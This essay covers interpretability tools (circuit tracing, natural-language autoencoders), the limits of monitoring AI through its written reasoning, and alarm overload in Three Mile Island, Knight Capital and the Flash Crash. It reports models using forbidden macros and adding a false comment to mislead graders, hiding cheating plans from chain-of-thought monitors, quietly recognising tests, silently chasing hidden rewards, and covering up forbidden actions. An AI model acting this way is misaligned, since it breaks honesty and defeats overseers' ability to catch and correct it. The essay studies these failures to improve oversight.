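By 2026 some researchers doubted that extracting features was necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in early image models mostly on design flaws and weak tools. In one early model, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were after ordinary design improvements that left the model's size and training data unchanged. Cammarata thinks people can now understand most neurons in language models too, including models with trillions of weights, but calls this a working hypothesis.

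The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes Goodfire's evidence on language models. When the company removed the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single function, and automated descriptions of them predicted their behavior. If these results hold, researchers can study the model itself rather than an approximation that misses part of its activity. But the model is still just as large, and someone still has to deal with millions of descriptions.

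A good score can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scanner measures so many spots that some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis had not allowed for this. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation therefore needs to score clearly higher on the real model than similar explanations do on a random one.

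Even from an accurate description, people learn only when a feature is active. Claude 3 Sonnet has features related to deception, but Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. A model needs a concept of deception to summarize a crime novel, for example. Features that people understand individually can still combine in ways that nobody understands, as the questions in Quinlan's decision trees did.

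### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on *circuit tracing*, a method for finding how features combine to produce one answer. The researchers built a substitute for the model in which features took the place of many of its neurons. They calculated how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the activity of the others, and drew the result as a network of arrows called an *attribution graph*. A raw graph is too big to read, so they removed the weakest connections and grouped similar features by hand.

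In one example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and then to Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This result is much better evidence for the graph than its plausibility, because a wrong graph would probably have led them to predict the wrong change.

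Such explanations take a lot of human work. Anthropic reported that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, and that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team had tried. At three hours a prompt, each success takes about 12 hours. Tracing one million answers, successfully or not, would take 1,500 people a full year. The researchers themselves judged which insights were satisfying, and the graphs describe the substitute model, which does not always behave like the original.

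Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method where people already know the answer. Other researchers have looked for tools that need fewer resources but show less. Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers, so for the Dallas question it should ideally show "Texas". It relies on a table of how much small changes at one layer affect later ones, averaged over many pieces of text, some of which contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each and largely discards the bad ones. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. Unlike a circuit, a list of these steps does not show how one led to the next.

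### Translating activity into text

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that produces ordinary paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. The score is

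1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a description that carries no information scores 0. The model copies wrote nonsense at first, so the researchers first trained them on another Claude model's summaries of text. This gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

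A description could score well on this measure without being true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the sentences carried the information. To check for such a code, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

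The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to finish a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. At the end of the first line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activation, and added the difference to the model's activity. This worked about half the time, and the new rhymes were usually "mouse" or "house".

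The tool has been most convincing when it led researchers to something they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as though the user were a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

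In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a calculation tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Its descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph, which takes more resources to produce, confirmed this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active from the start and outweighed those for the tool's result.

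Many statements in the descriptions are false. The researchers could confirm this for statements about the text the model was processing, because they had that text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements were right more often when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred over several neighboring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstruction score doubled, so a high score does not guarantee that a given statement is true.

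### Testing claims that nobody can look up

The most interesting statements are about the model's own state, and there is no text to compare them with. In one safety test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. It did not blackmail him, and in one case its written reasoning did not suggest that it had recognized a test, but a description of its internal activity included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

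Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such unspoken awareness in 16 percent of responses to a test of destructive behavior while coding and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks. The figure was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. They rewrote the questions in eleven tests to look more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed level in all eleven, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. It also rose when they strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested and fell when they weakened it. This is good evidence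 that the tool detects something real, but not that its percentages are right. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the share of responses that openly mentioned a test, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

In a harder trial, researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden motive, which was to do whatever it had learned automated graders prefer, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent had to discover the motive without access to the training data. The agent succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3 percent without it, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the agent still missed the motive in at least 85 percent of attempts, so its failure to find a hidden motive does not show that a model has none.

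The tool also replaces complex activations with a large volume of text. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token's activation in a 1,000-token answer takes roughly 375,000 words. At Brysbaert's reading speed, the answer takes three minutes to read and the descriptions take 26 hours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in anything longer than about 10,000 tokens. They suggest that AI agents could search and summarize the descriptions, but people would then have to check the agents' output as well.

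### Is the written reasoning true?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this *chain of thought* takes far less effort than any of the methods above. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers including Tomek Korbak and Yoshua Bengio, recommends checking it for signs of intended misbehavior. The paper also warns that this method misses some cases and that changes in how companies develop models could stop it from working.

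Experiments from the same year illustrate both warnings. Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one answer. When the hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI found that when it penalized a model during training for writing down its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing them down.

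Evidence from 2026 suggests that models are becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A more capable model may need to write down less of its reasoning, so this can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

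During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are stored series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. It didn't explain why in anything it wrote, but according to descriptions of its internal activity, the line was a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited its internal activity so that "reward" became "penalty", it gave odd numbers much more often, which is evidence that the formula had caused the even answers. However, the behavior depended on small details of the setup, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

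In all these cases the writing was readable, so a supervisor who judged it by its clarity would have found nothing wrong. Written reasoning can reveal a problem when the problem appears in it, but the absence of a problem from the reasoning is little evidence that none exists. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

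### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus. For years the team had mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account had been difficult to reach, but translating the networks' activity into text was proving workable. The team now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

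Most of Lindsey's reasons concern why such explanations are needed. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, people will have to inspect activations to catch what it leaves out. Claude and other AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time. Such an investigation can succeed without a full theory of the model because it only has to answer one question about one incident.

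Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made much the same move a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes its turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress. The main argument on the other side is in Cammarata's essay, that it would be odd to give up on understanding networks just as their neurons turn out to be readable. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because even if every neuron had a clear description, a company would still need a way to find the few that matter in a particular incident.

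Lindsey also writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect activations directly. In May, Anthropic said its tool for translating activity into text was too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model in training. It said its researchers read the descriptions for general themes and try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. That caution seems right. An investigator can use a tool that is often wrong if each lead can be confirmed in another way, as with the Russian answers that were traced to the faulty training data. A monitor has to be right much more often. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million conversations a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily, and at five minutes each, clearing them would take more than 100 people working full time.

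## The alarms at Three Mile Island

Operators of power stations and refineries faced too many alarms long before anyone tried to monitor a language model. The best-documented case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the staff took 2 hours and 22 minutes to stop a leak through one open valve.

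### A leak that looked like too much water

The reactor heated water under high pressure. In the steam generators, this water heated a separate supply of water, which turned into steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, kept the pressure high enough to stop the reactor's water from boiling.

*The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the report of the commission President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, gives the sequence of events. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m., the pumps feeding the steam generators began to stop. The reactor's water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to relieve the pressure. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the reactor and ended the chain reaction, but radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent as much heat as the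 chain reaction had. All of this was normal, but the relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds and instead stuck open.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began to add about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. However, the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill up, because a full tank would make the pressure hard to control. Edward Frederick, one of the two operators in the room, therefore shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

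The water in the reactor soon began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The operators took this as further evidence of too much water and started draining some off. *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, estimates that at one stage the system was losing more than 800 gallons a minute and gaining 50.

The staff finally shut a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift had suggested it, and another time that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the reactor core may have been above the water. Engineers who examined the core years later found that about half of it had melted. Little radioactivity escaped from the plant, however.

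Wiener considered supervision useful only if people notice, understand and act before the harm is done. At Three Mile Island, people spent nearly all the time trying to understand the problem, and closing the backup valve was quick once somebody thought of it.

### What the operators needed to know

The control room contained evidence of every important fault, but much of it was indirect or hard to recognize.

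| Fact | Evidence in the control room | Why the operators missed it |
|---|---|---|
| The relief valve was open | The pipe below it reached 285°F | A light suggested that the valve had closed, and the pipe was often close to 200°F because of a small leak |
| The reactor's water was boiling | Separate readings of pressure and temperature | No display showed that the combination meant steam |
| The reactor was losing water | An alarm at 4:11 for water collecting under the reactor building | The level in the pressurizer was high, and no gauge showed the level in the reactor |
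| The steam generators were getting no emergency water | Two lights showing closed valves | A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why they missed the other |

The light for the relief valve showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The light was meant to prevent a repeat, but it contributed to the accident. Without it, the operators might have taken the hot pipe more seriously. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the pipe's temperature to heat left over from when the valve had opened normally.

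The alarms did not help them choose between these explanations. Craig Faust, the other operator on duty, told the investigators he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators could not suppress unimportant alarms. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. A shift supervisor testified that even before the accident, the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

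Faust's complaint makes sense. An alarm that goes off every time the turbine stops gives no information to someone who already knows it has stopped, but it still lights a lamp and makes a noise. If each alarm takes five seconds to read, one person needs twelve and a half minutes to read 150 of them, but the water began to boil after five and a half minutes.

Having many signals also makes it easier to find support for a wrong idea. The operators thought they had too much water, and the most familiar gauge seemed to confirm this. They found one real fault after eight minutes, when Faust noticed the closed valves and opened them. Opening the valves did not significantly affect the outcome, but the fault gave the operators another problem to think about while the leak continued.

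The confusion lasted all day. That afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged core exploded inside the reactor building and raised the pressure there by 28 pounds per square inch. James Higgins, an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was in the control room but did not notice the explosion. Michie and Johnston quote his testimony that the sign of an explosion was one of many things happening, among alarms, pumps and valves, and that he was "thoroughly not able to follow what was going on".

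Partly by luck, investigators could later reconstruct events that Higgins had been unable to follow. The reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had attached a data recorder while the plant was starting up and never removed it.

### Was it operator error?

Other inquiries blamed the operators, since the accident would have been minor if they had left the emergency pumps on. The President's Commission agreed about the pumps but did not think this explained much. The operators were poorly trained for serious accidents, their written procedures were confusing, and nobody had passed on the lessons of a similar earlier incident.

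That incident took place in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and operators wrongly cut back the emergency water. No serious harm followed because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, who had far more than two hours to understand the problem, warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. He wrote it 13 months before the accident in Pennsylvania, but no new instructions reached the operators there.

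Michie and Johnston used the accident to introduce their case for systems that people can understand. They argued that designers must fit a system's information to human eyes and minds, or people will be unable to manage the system when it goes wrong. They expressed this as a ratio of comprehension to complexity. New technology gives people better tools for understanding and controlling their surroundings, but it also makes those surroundings more complex. If complexity grows faster, people lose control even as their tools improve. Michie and Johnston believed that industrial society had passed this point within the previous ten years.

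They offered no way to measure either half of the ratio, and their forecast that the computers of the 1990s would be unusable was wrong. Three Mile Island is also an awkward example for them. The reactor's condition could be put in one sentence that any of the operators would have understood: a relief valve is open and the water is boiling. This was well inside Michie's human window, unlike the moves in Thompson's chess table, so a better display could have solved much of the problem. The President's Commission thought that a few fairly inexpensive improvements to the control room would have made the accident much easier to manage. American regulators later required plants to show the actual position of such valves and how close the water was to boiling.

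### Milford Haven

Fifteen years later, operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales had a similar problem. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, the reverse of the error at Three Mile Island. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel, passed through the pressure relief system and overfilled a drum. A pipe broke, releasing about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries, and the damage cost around £48 million.

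In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They were expected to recognize, acknowledge and act on each one. The storm had first upset the plant about five hours earlier, so they would have had time to deal with the fault if they had known where to look.

The refinery's operators received alarms for hundreds of symptoms, most of which needed no separate action. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, now says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. By that rule, most of the messages in a flood like this should not have been alarms.

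### How many alarms can one person handle?

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, a British industry body, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. By its benchmarks, an average of one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running is very likely to be acceptable, two is manageable, five is probably too demanding, and more than ten is very likely unacceptable. The benchmarks are higher for the ten minutes after a major upset, when fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and more than 100 are definitely excessive. At Milford Haven the rate was about 125 per operator every ten minutes.

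The International Society of Automation adopted similar limits in its standard ISA-18.2 in 2009. Under the standard, an *alarm flood* begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes. European law doesn't set a number, but its rules on major industrial hazards include alarm management among the procedures a site's safety system must cover, according to a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021).

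To meet these limits, engineers review a plant's alarms one at a time, recording what could go wrong, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. If an alarm requires no action from the operator, they remove it or make it a log entry. They rank the rest by how bad the consequences would be and how soon they would follow. A common target is 80 percent low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high, because a high priority means little if most alarms have it. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) links this work to two measures a company can track, critical alarms per operator hour and "standing" alarms, which stay on for long periods.

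Other changes reduce repetition. If a tank's level hovers around its limit, the system can wait until the level has moved well away from the limit before allowing another alarm. When a pump stops, the system can show only the pump alarm and hide the low-flow and low-pressure alarms that are bound to follow. Operators can also "shelve" a faulty alarm for a fixed time, after which it returns.

Suppressing an alarm means guessing what caused it. Suppose the engineers at Three Mile Island had programmed the system to ignore a hot drain pipe for a while after the relief valve closed, since some heat is normal then. That rule would have relied on the same misleading signal as the light and hidden the best evidence of the leak. Suppression rules therefore need the same careful check as the rule that decides which applications a human reviewer sees. ABS, an American organization that certifies ships,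 lists uncontrolled suppression among the common faults of alarm systems, alongside floods of alarms and wrong priorities.

### Do plants and ships meet the limits?

Many plants do not meet EEMUA's target of one alarm per ten minutes. In 2009, Iman Izadi and colleagues published figures from a survey of 39 industrial plants, which averaged six alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, eight in power generation and nine in petrochemicals. Peak rates ranged from 180 to 350.

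These figures are old, but newer ones from ships, which face the same problem, are no more encouraging. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analyzed more than 40 million alarm-related events on 11 vessels. The Maritime Executive's *Incessant shipboard alarms can be solved with clear safety benefits* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the vessels met a generous limit of 30 alarms an hour, or five every ten minutes.

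One cruise ship had about 2,600 alarms a day, or 18 every ten minutes. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* gives the highest rate in the study as 4,691 in ten minutes, nearly eight a second. On ships whose engine rooms run unattended, alarms interrupted 63 percent of the crew's rest periods. Some crews silenced alarms without acknowledging them or physically bypassed the circuits, which is dangerous but unsurprising, since people have to sleep.

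The limits count alarms but do not measure whether the operator understands them. A plant could meet them by deleting useful alarms, and three alarms in ten minutes can still mislead an operator if one of them is wrong. The limits are a good test for overload, but meeting them shows only that operators would have time to supervise events. If a plant far exceeds them, its operators cannot be said to be supervising events.

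### Bainbridge's ironies

Automating more after accidents like these, so that less depends on confused people, can backfire. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they think people are slow and unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to. The operators they distrust are left with the cases that were too difficult for the designers to plan for.

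Bainbridge wrote that in most plants this leaves the operator two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Experiments on attention going back to the 1940s had shown that even motivated people cannot reliably watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers add alarms to help, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. If a computer controls a process because it can handle more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check each decision in real time and can at best see whether the results look acceptable. A good automatic system can even mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, and the operator then takes over a plant that is already in serious trouble.

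Operators need skill to take over, and people lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge argued that this applies to thinking as well as handling the controls. Operators remember best what they use often, and they learn good strategies by trying them and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant has been doing recently, which they would learn by controlling it by hand. She warned that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned to run them manually, and that later operators would not have this experience.

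Three Mile Island supports only part of her argument. The automatic systems handled the routine shutdown and left four men to deal with a combination of faults they had never seen at work or in a simulator. But the accident does not show that the men had lost understanding they once had. The plant had been in commercial operation for only three months, and the President's Commission criticized their training for never giving them the necessary understanding.

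Evidence of lost skill is better in aviation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly well by hand, even those who rarely practiced, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position without the moving map and recognizing that an instrument had failed. In medicine, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4 percent of those done without the aid afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so the AI may not explain the whole drop, but it is the sort of decline Bainbridge predicted. Similar worries have arisen about programmers.

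She recommended letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them regular practice in a realistic simulator, rather than giving up automation. The more reliable the system, the more of this practice operators need, because real failures give them so little. But a simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, and manual practice requires a process slow enough for a person to control.

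## Knight Capital and trading faster than human reaction

No operator could stay in practice by running a modern share-trading system by hand. On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American brokerage Knight Capital made more than 4 million unintended trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. Automated e-mails referring to the fault had begun going out an hour and a half before trading started.

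### The eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, investigated the failure. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the losses to old code called Power Peg. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Power Peg was part of Knight's router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A counter stopped Power Peg when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

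In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. It was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. Nobody else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to do so.

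When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 companies while processing 212 customer orders. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

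### Too fast, or not understood?

Between 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. They arrived at about 11 every ten minutes, just over the rate that engineers call an alarm flood, but they all described the same error, so staff needed to read only one. To understand it, they would also have needed to know that Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier and that no order should be reaching it. They had 89 minutes to work this out before the market opened, so the machine's speed does not explain why they missed the problem.

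Speed did matter once trading began at 9:30. Senior staff immediately saw a large position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen did not display limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these came from, and the router kept trading while they looked for the cause.

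Then they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. It was sensible to suspect the new code, since the trouble had started the morning it went into use. But without it, those servers ran Power Peg too, and the unwanted orders multiplied. The operators at Three Mile Island had made the same kind of mistake when they drained water from a reactor that already had too little.

Knight's staff could have stopped the router without first diagnosing the fault. If the losses grew steadily, they came to about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the router after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million. Knight had given its technology staff no guidance on when to disconnect it. Their hesitation is understandable, because the router alone handled at least one percent of American share trading, and disconnecting it over a false alarm would have been expensive. Wiener's warning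 about people who do not know when to turn a machine off applies well to this hesitation, but not to the unread e-mails.

### A crash that took minutes and an inquiry that took months

On 6 May 2010, the whole American market moved too fast for people to intervene. The "Flash Crash" began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. According to the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company was later identified as Waddell & Reed. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

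That rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level while buyers disappeared, so the rule let the program sell faster as the market weakened. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. The E-mini had lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4 percent in the next 23. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and went back up to $39.51 within about four minutes.

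The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out 12 days after the crash, and their final report nearly five months after it. The final report attributed the crash to the large sale in an already unsettled market and to the way other trading programs responded. Kirilenko and colleagues largely agree, concluding that high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could.

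Nearly five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) named a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of *spoofing*, or placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. His program kept several huge sell orders visible but far enough from the current price that hardly any were filled. On the day of the crash, it ran for more than two hours and put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the market. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. According to the CFTC (2016), he also agreed to admit its allegations.

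Sarao's guilty plea can establish what he did, but it doesn't show whether the market would have crashed without him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini order millisecond by millisecond and found almost no connection between orders as far from the current price as Sarao's and later price movements. They think it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, though they cannot rule out that some programs were watching for such orders. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, point to traders who normally keep prices in different markets close by buying in one and selling in another. When these traders stopped, the large seller had to rely on the buyers in a single market.

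These disputes may never be settled, because nobody can rerun the day and researchers don't have the code of the programs that were trading. Perhaps nobody understood the market those programs created together, even if each owner understood their own program.

The five-second pause did not require anyone to know why the market was falling. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, credited it with starting the recovery by giving traders time to enter new orders. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. Reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later, and the market recovered just after the data system began to label them as delayed. The labeling began so soon after the pause that the timing of the recovery fits both explanations.

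### Limits that act before people can

Regulators responded by requiring automatic controls on trading. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Other limits can halt trading in a single stock or across the whole market. People set these checks and limits in advance and regain control once trading has stopped.

| Limit | What triggers it | What the machine does | What people decide |
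|---|---|---|---|
| Check before each trade | An order looks mistaken or duplicated, or would take the firm over its credit or capital limit | Rejects the order | The firm sets the limits beforehand and reviews them at least once a year |
| Price band | Someone tries to trade a share too far from its recent average price | Blocks the trade, and pauses the share if the price stays at the edge of the band | Exchanges and the SEC set the width, and traders can change their orders during the pause |
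| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent in a day | Stops share trading for 15 minutes, or until the next day at 20 percent | Regulators and exchanges set the levels, and investors decide whether they still want to sell |
| Kill switch | A firm's orders or positions pass a limit, or a person presses it | Blocks new orders and cancels open ones | The firm decides when to reconnect |

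Knight would have had a limit of this kind if it had connected the account's $2 million limit to the router. Its unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so trading would have stopped after about a second. A limit on prices would have been less useful, because many of the mistaken trades happened at fairly normal prices. Knight's trades helped to move only 75 of the 154 shares by more than 5 percent, and 37 of those by more than 10 percent.

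But Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight checked orders before they entered the router but had no adequate checks on the orders the router sent out. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the rule requires. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice.

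Knight had made a similar mistake in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 failure, the first case the SEC had brought under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013). The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system "in response to its own aberrant behavior".

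According to Moise (2023), the first version of price bands, introduced after the Flash Crash, paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. It halted trading in large companies too often, sometimes because of a single mistaken trade, and trading restarted badly. The replacement, which exchanges began to introduce in 2013, prevents such mistaken trades. For most large companies, the band is 5 percent either side of the average price over the past five minutes, and trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, so a share can still fall because of bad news.

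People keep adjusting these rules. The LULD Operating Committee reviews the bands every year, and its *LULD 2025 Annual Report* compares the number of pauses with the previous year's by time of day and type of share. People can manage this kind of supervision because they have months to study events that each lasted seconds.

### How the limits have performed

A trading error in London in May 2022 tested two kinds of checks before trades, automatic limits and warnings to the trader. A Citigroup trader who wanted to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The automatic limits, which needed no human decision, blocked $255 billion of it, more than half. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order, and Swedish share prices briefly fell by nearly 8 percent. The warnings stopped none of the order. Britain's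 Financial Conduct Authority found that a pop-up had shown the trader 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible, and that the trader could dismiss it without reading the rest.

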